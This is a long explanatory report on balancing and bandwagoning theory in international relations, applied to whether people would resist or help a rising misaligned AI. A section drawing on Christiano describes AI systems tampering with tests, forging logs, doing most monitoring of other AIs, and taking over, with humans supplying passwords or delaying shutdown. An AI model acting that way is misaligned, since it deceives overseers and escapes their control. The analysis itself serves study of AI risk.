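# Balancing versus bandwagoning: whether people would oppose or join a rising AI

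## What do balancing and bandwagoning mean, and how does the question arise for AI?

In international relations, balancing means resisting a stronger or more threatening state, and bandwagoning means joining it. Scholars have argued since the late 1970s over which of the two states usually do when a power is rising. The answer affects how far a conqueror can expand. An expanding power will eventually meet a coalition that can stop it if each victory drives more states into opposition, but if victories attract followers, each conquest makes the next one easier.

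Leaders have often misjudged whether other states would balance or bandwagon. Stephen Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) gives the example of Japan, whose leaders were convinced that their pact with Germany and Italy would deter the United States from opposing Japanese expansion in the Far East. The pact instead led the United States to resist more vigorously and move closer to Britain and the Soviet Union.

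AI safety researchers have raised the possibility that AI systems could pursue their own goals and end up in control. Such systems would be a rising power that is not a state, and people would have to decide whether to resist or join them. The terms that scholars developed for states can also describe this choice.

### Anarchy, alliances and two ways of balancing

States live in what scholars call anarchy, meaning that no authority above them enforces their promises or protects the weak from the strong. According to *Grand Strategy* (2024), an explainer from Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, no state can be certain of another's intentions. Each therefore has to find its own means of defence rather than rely on goodwill alone, which scholars call self-help.

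An alliance is one of those means. Some scholars use the word only for formal treaties about the use of military force. Walt uses it more broadly, for any security cooperation between sovereign states, formal or informal.

A state balances internally by turning its own wealth, technology and people to military use. It balances externally by allying with others against a common danger, or by trying to keep its rivals from allying with one another. The United States and the Soviet Union relied mainly on internal balancing during the Cold War. As Defense Priorities notes, the Soviet Union could put more troops into Europe, so the United States sought an advantage in technology, above all in nuclear weapons. Allies mattered less to either side because no third great power could shift the balance between them. The best-known case of external balancing is the coalition of capitalist democracies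 and the communist Soviet Union against Nazi Germany.

The debate over bandwagoning has mostly been about alliances, but looking only at alliances misses a good deal of resistance. Parent and Rosato (2015), in *Balancing in Neorealism*, found that over the past two centuries great powers typically avoided balancing through alliances but consistently armed themselves and copied their rivals' military advances.

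### Three definitions of bandwagoning

According to Randall Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), Kenneth Waltz brought the term "bandwagoning" into the theory of alliances in his *Theory of International Politics* (1979). In Waltz's definitions, which consider only power, a state bandwagons when it joins the stronger coalition and balances when it allies with the weaker one.

Walt defined balancing and bandwagoning as responses to threat rather than power. The strongest state is not always the most dangerous, because danger also depends on factors such as how near a state is and how aggressive it seems. In Walt's words, as quoted by Schweller, balancing is allying with others against the prevailing threat, and bandwagoning is "alignment with the source of danger".

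Under these two definitions, the same act can count as both balancing and bandwagoning. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union together outspent Germany on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1, according to figures in Walt's *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988). A state that joined the Allies because it feared Germany was therefore joining the stronger side, which Waltz would call bandwagoning, and opposing the source of danger, which Walt would call balancing.

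Schweller returned to the ordinary meaning of "bandwagon", a candidate, side or movement that gathers followers through its own momentum. People join because it looks likely to win, either freely or because they have resigned themselves to something they cannot stop. Schweller argued that states mostly bandwagon for gain, and that Walt had described something closer to surrender.

Whether a state counts as bandwagoning can depend on the definition used, as an invented case shows. A strong state, A, threatens its neighbour B. A third state, C, has nothing to fear from A and has long wanted a strip of B's land. A offers C the strip in return for help, and C accepts. For Waltz this is bandwagoning, because A is the stronger side. For Schweller it is a clear case of bandwagoning, because C has joined the likely winner for profit. By Walt's definitions C has neither balanced nor bandwagoned, since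 both are responses to a significant threat and C faced none.

B gives in to A's threat of invasion and becomes its ally. A fourth state, D, lies between the two camps and considers them equally dangerous, but it joins A because it expects A to win and does not want to be on the losing side. Schweller gives a similar case from the War of the Spanish Succession, when the Italians, who had no great love for either the Bourbons or the Habsburgs, went over to the Austrians after an Austrian victory.

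| Decision | Waltz | Walt | Schweller |
|---|---|---|---|
| C joins A to get some of B's land | Bandwagoning | Outside the test | Bandwagoning |
| B submits to A under threat of invasion | Bandwagoning | Bandwagoning | Capitulation |
| D joins A to be on the winning side | Bandwagoning | Outside the test | Bandwagoning |

The definition therefore partly decides how common bandwagoning looks. Suppose that ten states surround A, and that A is stronger than all its opponents together. A threatens five of them; four resist and one submits. Of the five it does not threaten, four join it for a share of the spoils and one stays out. Under Walt's definitions, which apply only to the five threatened states, there are four balancers and one bandwagoner. Under Waltz's, there are four balancers and five bandwagoners. Under Schweller's, there are four of each and one state that capitulates.

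Schweller complained that Walt's approach "stacks the deck" in favour of balancing. The complaint is fair against the broad claim that balancing prevails in international politics, which Walt and others did make. It has less force on the narrower question of how states respond to threats, because states that face no threat provide no evidence about those responses. Schweller's own definition also biases the result, because it excludes those who joined under compulsion, which makes it less surprising that the rest joined for gain. He does not apply the definition strictly either, since later in the same article he writes of weak states that bandwagon to appease a threat.

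Unless attributed to a named author, "bandwagoning" in this report means joining the stronger or more threatening side, whether out of fear or for gain. The definition includes both motives because either could lead people to side with a rising power.

### Capitulation, buck-passing and hiding

Capitulation means joining a threatening power only because it compels you to. Schweller argues that coercion often backfires on the dominant partner, because an unwilling ally looks for revenge and deserts at the first chance. So a power that gathered its allies by force may be weaker than you would expect from its number of allies.

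A state can also decline to join the threatening power but leave others to resist it, which is called buck-passing. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, give two motives for it. A state may want to avoid burdens that it thinks unnecessary, or it may expect to come out relatively stronger if it stands aside while other powers weaken each other by fighting. Their example, which they take from Waltz, is the 1930s. When Hitler's troops occupied the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was the occasion for Britain to take the lead against Germany. Some leaders in both countries could also hope that Germany and Russia would fight each other to exhaustion. Buck-passing can let the aggressor defeat its opponents one at a time, even if together they could have stopped it.

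Hiding means taking neither side and trying to escape notice. The historian Paul Schroeder uses that word, and Schweller prefers "distancing". He compares the state that hides to Odysseus, whom the Cyclops promised to eat last. Being last helps because the aggressor may first exhaust itself, quarrel with its partners over the spoils or lose public support at home. A buck-passer relies on someone else to resist the aggressor, whereas a state that hides may hope for that but mainly wants to stay out of the way.

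These categories describe motives, which are hard to judge from outside. When the Soviet Union signed a pact with Nazi Germany in 1939, Stalin may have been siding with Hitler to divert a German attack elsewhere, or leaving France and Britain to balance against Germany. Schweller asks whether these two aims were the same.

### Misaligned AI and the people who might help it

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to fellow researchers, Paul Christiano describes one way such a system could arise. Developers often cannot judge an AI's decisions directly, so they let it act, measure the results and reward it for results they like. This trains the system to produce good measurements, which it can sometimes do by tampering with them. An AI that writes software, for example, might write code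 that breaks the tests meant to check it, or create false logs to hide its errors. If people catch the tampering and penalise it, the system may learn to behave well, or it may learn to tamper only where nobody is likely to notice. Christiano thinks it is unclear which it would learn.

An AI takeover happens when an AI, or a group of AIs, takes control of humanity's future against people's will. Christiano uses "takeover" as shorthand for "total human disempowerment". In the scenario he considers most likely, AI systems already run factories and data centres, operate robots, write most code and make most trades before anything goes wrong, and they would fight any war. They also do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, because events move too fast for people to follow. He thinks that if all those systems set out to disempower humanity, they would quite probably succeed.

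Such systems would hardly need human allies. At the other extreme, Christiano said that if every system built with the methods in use when he spoke had turned on people at once, people would probably have been all right. Human help could matter most between these extremes, when an AI is capable enough to be dangerous but still lacks things that people can supply. It also matters if only some AI systems turn against people while others keep guarding against those systems.

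An AI would most obviously need people for physical work. One that runs on a company's servers may be able to plan an operation in detail but have no way to move a machine, carry a storage drive out of a building or repair a power supply. It also generally lacks legal standing, so it would need a person to open a bank account, lease a warehouse or own a firm on its behalf. In most organisations, people still control access because they hold the passwords and keys, or have the authority to approve a purchase or switch off an alarm. Some of the most valuable help might be inaction, as when an official delays acting on an order to shut a system down. All of this help would become less valuable as AI systems came to run more of the world themselves, so people would have the most to offer early on, when they could also still do the most to resist.

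The vocabulary of alliances fits such situations fairly well. A government that develops its own means of detecting and shutting down dangerous systems is balancing internally. If it pools those means with other governments, it is balancing externally, and if it waits for them to act, it is passing the buck. An engineer who gives an AI her password because it threatens her family is capitulating. A colleague who feels no threat but does the same for a promised fortune is like C, the state that wanted its neighbour's land. Under Walt's definition, that colleague would not count as bandwagoning, even though the AI gets the password in both cases.

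All these people know what they are dealing with, but many of those who helped a misaligned AI might not. A contractor might take instructions by email from a client he believes to be human, and a manager might approve an AI's work because of logs the AI had forged. Deceived helpers could be as useful to an AI as willing ones, and perhaps easier to find. But they have not chosen a side, so the dispute over balancing and bandwagoning, which is about how actors choose sides, applies only to people who help knowingly. Deceived helpers may also stop if they learn the truth, whereas knowing helpers have already taken it into account.

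A knowing helper, in this sense, is someone who understands that an AI is gaining power against the will of the people responsible for it and helps anyway. Such a person may still be badly wrong about the reward. Mussolini joined Hitler expecting to gain and brought ruin on Italy, but he knew whose side he was taking. It is harder to classify someone who knows that an AI is seizing power but believes its false assurance that it will use that power well, because that person has chosen a side on the basis of a lie.

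## Why did Waltz and Walt expect states to resist the strong?

Kenneth Waltz and Stephen Walt both argued that a state that joins a dominant power then depends on that power for its survival. In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz drew this conclusion from the structure of the international system, leaving aside the character of leaders and governments. Walt kept most of Waltz's reasoning but held that states respond to threat, of which power is only one part.

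### Waltz's argument from survival

Waltz argues that under anarchy, a state has to secure its survival before it can safely pursue wealth, influence or a quiet life, and that power is a means to that security. In a passage Schweller quotes, Waltz accepts that states would join the stronger side if they wanted to maximize their power, but he thinks their first concern is "to maintain their positions in the system". Schweller objects that this is true only of states content with what they have.

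Waltz argues that states should fear the stronger side. A coalition that is stronger than its neighbours can attack them or dictate terms, and even if it means well now, its intentions may change. In *Testing theories of alliance formation*, Walt quotes Waltz's conclusion that secondary states, those below the first rank, "flock to the weaker side" if they are free to choose. They are safer there, and their partners value them more.

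Waltz attaches two conditions to this claim. The state must be free to choose, which a country under occupation is not. The weaker coalition, with its new members, must also be strong enough to deter or defend against an attack. If no possible coalition could do that, joining the weaker side would not make a state safer, so on Waltz's argument it would have no reason to resist.

Waltz contrasts states with politicians competing to lead a party. While the contest is open, the candidates build coalitions against one another. Once one candidate looks likely to win, nearly everyone else hurries to join that side. The party needs a leader, so even members who preferred someone else want the contest settled. The losers may also gain something from the winner, such as a government post, and losing does not put their safety at risk. But no great power wants another to win, because the victor could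 do as it liked with the losers and with its own weaker partners.

The contrast depends on what happens to the losers, so it can apply to people as well as states. People who expected to keep their lives and property under a rising AI, much as they would under a new government, would have the party politician's reasons to join early. If they thought it could dispose of them once it had won, they would have the same reason to resist as Waltz's states.

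Waltz argued in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that even if a dominant power acts with restraint now, weaker states will still worry about its future conduct. He cites the resistance that Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler met when they sought dominance. He also notes that the last four grand coalitions, two against Napoleon and one in each world war, collapsed once they had won. That fits his argument, since victory removes the common enemy and leaves the partners facing one another's power.

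### Does the theory predict behaviour or only outcomes?

Waltz's readers have disagreed about whether he was predicting that most states balance, or only that balances of power tend to form, whatever most states do. Fiammenghi, in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011), found both claims in Waltz's 1979 book and no clear choice between them. Waltz describes the balance of power as a result that no state need have intended, much as firms seeking profit can drive prices down without wanting to. But when he discusses how states compete and learn from one another, he stresses pressures that make them behave alike.

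Suppose one state is growing stronger and only one of its four rivals responds, but that rival arms heavily enough to match it. If the theory predicts how each state will behave, it is wrong about three of the four rivals, but if it predicts only that a balance will return, it is right. On the second reading, a rising AI could win over most people and still fail, provided a few governments or companies with enough resources opposed it. Resistance by a large majority would achieve little if the majority lacked the means to stop the AI.

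By 2000 Waltz mostly treated his theory as a prediction about outcomes rather than about how each state behaves. He wrote that it does not lead one to expect that states will "always or even usually" balance, and he called it a "numerical fallacy" to think that a count of bandwagoning states could refute him. He acknowledged that bandwagoning may take less effort than balancing and promise more concrete rewards, and that many states lack the resources to do anything else. Such states may have to join the stronger side and regret it afterwards, he wrote. He still expected major states to show a strong tendency to balance when they have to, which is a claim about behaviour, but a narrower one than his critics had been testing.

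This makes the theory a poor guide to what any one actor will do. Christensen and Snyder observed that one can sometimes deduce both a policy and its opposite from the theory for the same state. John Mearsheimer, another prominent realist, went further in *Reckless States and Realism* (2009). He noted that Waltz assumes states often behave recklessly, and concluded that the theory is most useful as an account of how the world should work. On that reading, weak actors should resist the strong but won't necessarily do so.

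### From power to threat

Walt wanted to explain the choices states actually make. He argued that four things determine how threatening a state is. The first is aggregate power, its total resources, including population, industry and armed forces. The second is proximity, since a neighbour can usually do more harm than an equally strong state far away. The third is offensive capability, because an army that can seize territory is more alarming than one that can only defend its own. The fourth is how aggressive other states believe its intentions to be. If two states are equally powerful, Walt expects others to align against the one that seems more aggressive. He admits that the balance of threats would be hard to measure, but says the same of the balance of power.

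Walt used the two world wars to show that power alone doesn't explain which side states join. In the First World War, according to figures from the historian Paul Kennedy, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9 per cent of world industrial production, against 19.2 per cent for Germany and Austria-Hungary. A state that simply joined the weaker side would have chosen Germany. The United States instead joined Germany's enemies, giving them 51.7 per cent even without Russia. Walt argued that it did so because Germany's aggressive conduct made it more dangerous than its stronger opponents.

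These totals overstate the case somewhat. The United States alone accounted for about 32 per cent of world production, so Britain and France without Russia had just under 20 per cent, almost the same as their opponents. When the United States declared war in April 1917, Russia was in revolution and its army was failing. Americans could reasonably have thought they were joining a side in danger of becoming the weaker one.

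The Allies' large advantage in defence spending during the Second World War is harder to explain by power alone. But Hitler did much to create that coalition by invading the Soviet Union and later declaring war on the United States, so its size shows less about how states choose sides than it seems to. The coalition's survival is better evidence for Walt. By 1944 the Allies were plainly stronger than Germany, yet none of the three main partners joined the weaker side or made a separate peace.

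The early Cold War also supports him. In 1950 the United States produced about 40 per cent of gross world product and the Soviet Union 13.5 per cent, and American air and naval forces were far superior. Western European governments still allied with the United States. Soviet troops were stationed in the middle of Germany, while the United States was across an ocean.

Although Waltz and Walt defined balancing differently, Waltz reasoned much as Walt did about particular cases. He thought Europeans accepted American leadership partly because a dominant power is better at a distance than next door. He also wrote that China stayed close to the Soviet Union until it came to see the United States as less of a threat and the Soviet Union as more of one.

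### When Walt expected states to join

Walt gave two motives for bandwagoning. A state may join the threatening side to appease it, hoping it will attack somebody else, or to share in the spoils. His examples of the second motive are Mussolini's declaration of war on France in 1940, the Soviet entry into the war against Japan in 1945, and the choices of Italy and Romania in the First World War. Each state hoped to gain territory by joining what it believed was the stronger side.

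He also named three conditions that make bandwagoning somewhat more likely: the state is weak, it has no available allies, or the war is nearly over. A weak state has less reason to resist because it bears the risks while adding little to the chance of success. Suppose a coalition has a 40 per cent chance of stopping an aggressor. A large state that joined might raise the chance to 70 per cent, which could be worth the aggressor's anger. A small state might raise it to 41 per cent and face the same anger, so it has more reason to be on good terms with the likely winner.

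A fairly strong state can be in the same position if it lacks allies, because it may be unable to stop the aggressor alone. Timing also matters, because one more ally may tip the balance while the outcome of a war is in doubt. Once one side has nearly won, opposing it changes little and joining it may still bring a reward.

Beliefs about the aggressor's intentions also matter. In *The Origins of Alliances*, Walt expected states to balance against a power that seems unalterably aggressive. Appeasement makes sense only if the threatening power can be satisfied, or at least diverted. If it will attack its followers whatever they do, they gain nothing by helping it except perhaps time. Offers of good treatment could therefore help a rising power recruit people who already fear it, if they believe the offers.

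Bandwagoning is risky because it depends on that belief. In *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985), Walt wrote that allying with the dominant power "means placing one's trust in its continued benevolence". The dominant power may treat its followers well while it still needs their help to win. But their help makes it stronger, so it then needs them less, and they are less able to punish it for breaking a promise. Walt thought it safer to join states that cannot readily dominate their allies. A state also gains more influence by joining the more vulnerable side.

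According to Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' reading notes, Walt also argued that members of a balancing alliance have reason to believe one another because each is defending itself. A dominant power that wants followers has to make a sacrifice, such as giving up forces or territory it would need to attack them, to show that it will not turn on them later.

A state that resists an aggressor may still have to trust its allies. Poland fought Germany from 1939 and was formally on the winning side, but it ended the war under Soviet domination. Waltz recognizes this danger when he contrasts international politics with party politics, warning that victory can leave the weaker members of the winning coalition at the mercy of the stronger ones. The argument for balancing is strongest when the available partners would be too weak, too distant or too evenly matched to take the aggressor's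 place.

### What would count against each theory

Since Waltz rejects counting cases as a test of his theory, even a long list of bandwagoning states would not refute it. A lasting imbalance would count against the theory if several major states had the means to oppose the dominant one but did not arm or form alliances to do so. States that regularly disregarded the balance of power and kept their independence would also count against it, because he says such states must expect to suffer for it.

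Decades of imbalance could pass without clearly contradicting Waltz. He says that his theory cannot predict when a balance will return. He also allows that a dominant power may suppress balancing, as he thinks the United States did in Europe, and that weak and divided states may be unable to combine against such a power, as in the Western Hemisphere.

His forecasts from 2000 are hard to judge for the same reason. He correctly expected China to become a great power, but he thought it would do so "even without trying very hard", because growth of 7 to 9 per cent a year doubles an economy every eight to ten years. If a balance returns because one country has grown rich, that fits his prediction about outcomes but is little evidence of whether states resist the strong. His forecast about Japan was closer to a test of behaviour. He expected Japan to become less reluctant to build nuclear weapons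 as memories of the Second World War faded and doubts about American protection grew. By 2025 it had not built any.

Walt's theory is easier to test because it is about what threatened states do. His own survey of alliances found far more balancing than bandwagoning. The theory would be weakened if strong states with allies available often joined the most threatening power while the outcome was still open, or if states usually allied against the strongest power when a weaker one was plainly more dangerous.

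It is hard to establish how threatened a state felt. According to Schweller, the political scientist Robert Kaufman argued that the democracies were slow to respond to Hitler even though he had given ample warning of his aims, contrary to Walt's theory. Walt replied that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous before the Munich agreement of 1938 and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939, when German troops marched into Prague. That is a reasonable reading of the 1930s, but the same defence could excuse almost any delay, since Walt's defenders can always say that the threat was not yet clear. A fair test needs evidence of what leaders feared before they chose sides, from sources such as cabinet minutes and private letters, because inferring their fears from their alliances would assume that the theory is correct.

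## Why did Schweller think states join the strong for gain?

In 1994 Schweller argued that scholars had overlooked states that join a rising power they have little reason to fear. Walt had examined only threatened states, which left out those that joined for gain. Realists had also assumed that every state puts security first, although some care more about gaining territory or prestige. On this view, states balance only when threatened, to keep what they have. They usually bandwagon to get something they want, and an opportunity is enough to make them do it.

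### The states missing from Walt's count

Walt took his cases from the Middle East and Southwest Asia after the Second World War. Schweller pointed out that every state there had faced external threats throughout the period. He borrowed a comparison from Arnold Wolfers, an earlier realist, who observed that almost anyone inside a burning house will run for the exit. Their behavior shows little about what people do when there is no fire. A harder test of balancing, which Walt's cases could not provide, is whether states that an aggressor does not directly threaten still oppose it for the sake of their long-term security.

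Other scholars then applied Walt's findings to international politics as a whole. Stephen Van Evera, for example, called bandwagoning a "rare event". Yet when he defended the American deployment against Iraq in 1990–91, he warned that if Iraq kept Kuwait, it might seize the other Gulf states, and that Syria, Jordan, Yemen and Lebanon might then give in to Iraq. Schweller noticed that this was a bandwagoning argument. He added that a military build-up can alarm its target and still attract third states, which may expect to profit from it or want protection against another state.

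Schweller still called Walt's theory "impressive and convincing" and defended it against some of its critics, who had argued that insecure governments often join a threatening power to stay in office. Schweller replied that a state with weak institutions and an illegitimate leader is a weak state, and that Walt already expected weak states to bandwagon more often. He also accepted that nobody had matched Walt's survey of alliances in those regions or proposed a comprehensive theory to replace his.

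Walt tested whether states choose their allies for economic and military aid, and his conclusion is a problem for Schweller. As Schweller reports, Walt found that aid by itself has "relatively little impact on alliance choices". If states join the strong for gain, the superpowers' money should have bought more loyalty than it did. Schweller could answer that aid is worth little compared with a province, and that a state courted by both superpowers could often collect from one without giving up much to the other. Still, the finding suggests that modest payments rarely change the alignment of a state with serious security worries.

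### Does every state put security first?

Waltz had argued that states on the weaker side are safer and that their partners value them more. Schweller found this curious and offered Italy in 1936 as a counterexample. Mussolini wanted to dominate the Mediterranean. Hitler supported that ambition and Britain and France did not, so Mussolini expected more appreciation and more freedom of action as Hitler's junior partner than in the weaker Anglo-French camp. The partnership ruined Italy, but Schweller blamed this on America's entry into the war, which left Italy on the weaker side.

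His other example is a conversation in Moscow in 1940, when the British ambassador, Stafford Cripps, urged Stalin to help restore the European balance of power against Germany. Stalin replied that the old balance had oppressed the Soviet Union as well as Germany, and that he would act to prevent its return. The appeal meant little to Stalin because he disliked what the balance had protected. But he may not have been candid. He had a pact with Hitler to preserve and good reason to avoid provoking him, so he may also have answered out of fear and a wish to gain time.

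Schweller concluded from such cases that compatible political goals matter more than imbalances of power or threat when states choose allies. Satisfied states will join the coalition that defends the existing order, even when it is the stronger side, while dissatisfied states will join a rising power that wants to overturn it.

### Lions, lambs, jackals and wolves

Schweller proposed a measure of what a state wants. Let x be how much it will sacrifice to gain more of what it values, and y how much it will sacrifice to defend what it already has. Its interest is x − y. If the result is negative, the state is broadly satisfied and has status-quo aims, and if it is positive, the state is revisionist. He named four types of state, ordered by this measure. The numbers below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10.

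| Type | x | y | x − y | What Schweller expects it to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 2 | 9 | −7 | Balance, or pass the buck |
| Lamb | 1 | 2 | −1 | Appease, hide, or follow a trend |
| Jackal | 8 | 7 | +1 | Join an aggressor for a share of the spoils |
| Wolf | 10 | 1 | +9 | Attack, even at the risk of ruin |

Lions are satisfied great powers. They often created the existing order and benefit most from it, so they will fight hard to preserve it, although they are tempted to let others do the work if they think others will. Lambs will sacrifice little either to expand or to defend themselves, often because they are weak or because their societies are bitterly divided. Jackals want more than they have, but they also have something to lose, so they are cautious and prefer to let a stronger state do the fighting. Wolves care so little for what they have that they will risk all of it. Schweller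 quotes Hitler telling his commanders in August 1939, "We have nothing to lose; we have everything to gain." Wolves don't bandwagon themselves, because they are the states that others join.

The lamb and the jackal are only two points apart in the table, much closer than the lamb is to the lion or the jackal is to the wolf. Yet a lamb will sacrifice little for anything, while a jackal will sacrifice a lot both to expand and to defend itself. Subtracting y from x hides this difference. A state with x = 9 and y = 10 would also score −1, the same as the lamb, but it would resist almost any attack. Adding the two numbers recovers some of the lost information, since the lamb's total is 3 and the jackal's is 15. Schweller's verbal descriptions do use both quantities, so the problem is mainly that he places the four types on a single line.

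Schweller also mixes a state's willingness to resist with its ability to do so. A country may put up little resistance because it does not much value its independence or because it has almost no army, and x − y is supposed to measure only the first. His list of lambs in the 1930s includes Czechoslovakia, Austria and France. France had one of the largest armies in Europe and declared war on Germany in 1939, which is hard to reconcile with a state that would sacrifice little to defend itself. The label "lamb" fits Vichy France, after the defeat of 1940, much better.

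For the system as a whole, Schweller thinks strength matters too. He expects the existing order to last when the states that support it are far stronger than those that want to change it. Suppose two lions together hold 45 per cent of all military strength, a wolf 35 per cent and a fourth state 20 per cent. If the fourth state stays neutral, the lions lead the wolf by 45 to 35. If it is a jackal and joins the wolf, the wolf's side leads by 55 to 45. Each state has the same share of strength in both cases, so a theory based only on the distribution of power cannot distinguish them.

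If people differ in the same way, their fear of a rising AI would not reliably predict who might help it. Someone with a comfortable life and modest ambitions might refuse a large reward, while someone who resented the existing order might need only a small one. A study of only frightened people would miss those who joined for gain without feeling threatened, the same gap that Schweller found in Walt's evidence.

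### How a bandwagon gathers speed

Schweller describes four kinds of bandwagoning. In jackal bandwagoning, a lesser power that also wants to change the status quo joins a rising aggressor to share the spoils. Piling on means joining the winner once the outcome of a war seems settled, to claim a reward or escape punishment. In wave-of-the-future bandwagoning, states join a power or movement because they believe it is the future, as many Japanese believed of Germany after its victories in 1940. In the domino effect, an outside event such as a revolution sets off bandwagoning in one country, which then spreads to its neighbours.

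A jackal may help an aggressor just by staying out of the opposing coalition. An aggressor that is already stronger than its opponents does not need more soldiers, but it must stop those opponents from finding new partners. It can let a jackal take some territory in return for a promise not to join them. The jackal may also have a defensive motive, since the territory could help it resist the aggressor later.

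Schweller calls bandwagoning of any kind positive feedback, because early success leads to more success, like a ball rolling downhill. Balancing is negative feedback, because each success produces resistance that pushes the system back towards its starting point. Suppose that four states will join a rising power once its chance of winning reaches 50, 60, 70 and 80 per cent, and that each new follower adds ten points to that chance. At 45 per cent nobody joins. A victory that raises the chance to 50 per cent brings in the first state, which raises it to 60 and brings in the next, until all four have joined and the chance is 90 per cent. If the victory had instead driven a neutral state into the opposing camp, and this had lowered the chance by ten points, it would have fallen to 40 per cent.

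The direction of the feedback depends on how other states respond, so a small change in their attitudes can produce a very different result. Positive feedback is not always harmful. Schweller counts the spread of democracy through Eastern Europe in 1989 as a bandwagon, and he thinks states that join a coalition defending the existing order can make that order more stable.

### Louis XIV's paid allies

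Schweller's best evidence for bandwagoning by reward comes from Louis XIV of France, who became the dominant ruler in Europe between 1667 and 1679. In 1667 Louis attacked Spain's possessions in the Low Countries. Emperor Leopold I headed the Austrian branch of the Habsburgs, the family that also ruled Spain, but rather than defend his relatives he signed a secret treaty with Louis in 1668 that divided the Spanish empire between them in advance. France would get the Southern Netherlands, Franche-Comté, Naples, Sicily, Spanish Navarre and the Philippines, and in return Louis gave up his claim to the Spanish crown.

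Louis next prepared to attack the Dutch Republic, which had formed the Triple Alliance with England and Sweden to restrain him. He bought off both of its partners. In the Treaty of Dover in 1670, Charles II of England agreed to a joint attack in exchange for £225,000 a year and territory around the Scheldt estuary. Sweden changed sides in April 1672. Louis also offered subsidies to several German rulers, including those of Bavaria, Cologne and Münster, and Leopold signed a promise of neutrality. By the time war began in 1672, Louis had the support or neutrality of nearly all the powers that had opposed him a few years earlier. After the peace of 1679, one statesman of the time wrote that France had "already become the arbiter of Europe".

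Walt's definition of bandwagoning fits these rulers badly, because they were not giving in to a French ultimatum. But several of them did not cooperate with Louis for long. Leopold was fighting France by 1673, alongside Spain and the Dutch. Charles made peace in 1674 after Parliament refused to fund the war, and Cologne and Münster left the war that same year. Louis's payments helped him greatly by isolating the Dutch Republic when he attacked, but they did not prevent a hostile coalition from forming once his armies had shown their strength. Walt and Waltz would have predicted this kind of balancing, but it was too weak to stop Louis from gaining Franche-Comté in the war.

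States that join a strong power for gain can also leave it for gain, and this hurt Louis XIV a generation later. Schweller notes that Portugal and the Duke of Savoy deserted France during the War of the Spanish Succession because they hoped to gain at Spain's expense.

### Napoleon's clients and partners

Napoleon used land in much the same way. In a treaty of August 1805 he promised to take every opportunity to increase the power and splendour of Bavaria's ruling house, and Bavaria promised him 20,000 soldiers. The following year he grouped his German clients into the Confederation of the Rhine as a counterweight to Austria and Prussia. He enlarged Bavaria, Baden, Württemberg and Hesse-Darmstadt at the expense of their tiny neighbours. Schweller says that these middling states joined him voluntarily, to gain power and territory.

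Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, disputes this reading of the period. He argues that Austria's defeat at Austerlitz brought the German states under French influence, and that their rulers had no real choice but to collaborate. The Bavarian treaty counts against his argument, because it was signed more than three months before Austerlitz, which was fought in December 1805. Still, Bavaria probably had motives besides greed. Austria was a dangerous neighbour, and its army invaded Bavaria in September 1805. The Bavarians could want both French protection and Austrian land, and if Austria was the more pressing threat, Walt could reasonably call their choice balancing.

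Baden's motives are just as hard to separate. The preamble to its treaty with France gave a defensive reason, that renewed war threatened the independence of the German states. The historian R. B. Mowat, whom Schweller follows, dismissed this as a pretext because Baden had already gained a good deal of territory through French support in 1802–03. Mowat may well be right, but he inferred Baden's motive from the territory it had gained.

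The Russian case gives more support to Whiteneck. In June 1807 Napoleon beat the Russian army at Friedland, and Tsar Alexander I made peace and became his ally. Schweller stresses the generous terms. Napoleon offered Alexander a better frontier, control over Finland and European Turkey, and encouragement to expand in Asia. In exchange, Alexander was to join the blockade of British trade, press Denmark and Sweden to do the same, and send his navy to help capture Gibraltar. Whiteneck stresses that Alexander accepted only after a crushing defeat, to save his army and his country from collapse.

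Whiteneck lists ten occasions on which a state left a British-led coalition between 1793 and 1807. Eight followed a lost battle, an invasion, an occupation or the threat of one. The other two resulted from a quarrel over Poland and Tsar Paul's hostility to Britain. France did not simply buy off any of these states. Whiteneck calls the departures the actions of temporarily defeated powers, which returned to the fight when they could. By his count, Austria was at war with France for 13 years of the period and Prussia for 8.

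Defeat explains why Alexander stopped fighting, but he could have made peace without becoming Napoleon's partner. The rewards help to explain why he went further. When France and Austria went to war in 1809, he could have held the balance between them, but he let France win. Prussia was as ready as Russia to bandwagon, but Napoleon preferred to plunder it. Its foreign minister, Karl von Hardenberg, had proposed a three-way alliance with France and Russia to fight Britain and redraw the map of Europe, and Napoleon refused. He took a third of Prussia's territory and nearly half its subjects, and he left French garrisons there until it paid an indemnity that he could raise at will.

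Schweller argues that the coalition against Napoleon would never have formed if Napoleon had not attacked his own allies and neutrals. The coalition looks like a textbook case of balancing, because by February 1814 it had twice as many soldiers as France. But Russia, Prussia, Austria and Spain had all tried to get along with Napoleon, and he made it impossible. The historian Paul Schroeder, quoted in John Vasquez's *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs* (1997), makes the same point: "They resisted because France kept on attacking them."

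There is good evidence for this. Spain was France's ally when Napoleon deposed its royal family in 1808, and the war that followed gave British troops a foothold on the continent. Austria and Prussia sent soldiers to help Napoleon invade Russia in 1812. But Alexander had already begun to break with the blockade at the end of 1810 because it damaged Russian trade, so the partnership was failing before the invasion. Whiteneck gives Britain more of the credit. Its subsidies to allies rose from £9.5 million in 1793–1802 to £23.25 million in 1803–12, and from 1808 it kept an army on the continent. In his account, whether states fought or stood aside depended on how much money and military support Britain offered them.

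The claim also causes trouble for Schweller's own theory. If Napoleon was a wolf, as Schweller says, he wanted far more than he had and was not much afraid of losing it. A conqueror like that will sooner or later want something that belongs to his followers, and the more he conquers, the fewer other targets remain. The attacks on Spain and Russia would then be typical of such a ruler, and even a wiser Napoleon would have lost his followers. Waltz had warned that those who help the strongest power will end up at its mercy. Spain and Prussia, which had both sided with Napoleon, are good evidence for him.

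### Can interest be measured before the choice?

The x − y measure explains an alliance only if you can estimate x and y without looking at the alliance. If we conclude that Hungary was a jackal because it joined Germany, we have labeled its decision without explaining it. Schweller gives no procedure for assigning the numbers, and most of his examples are states whose choices he already knew.

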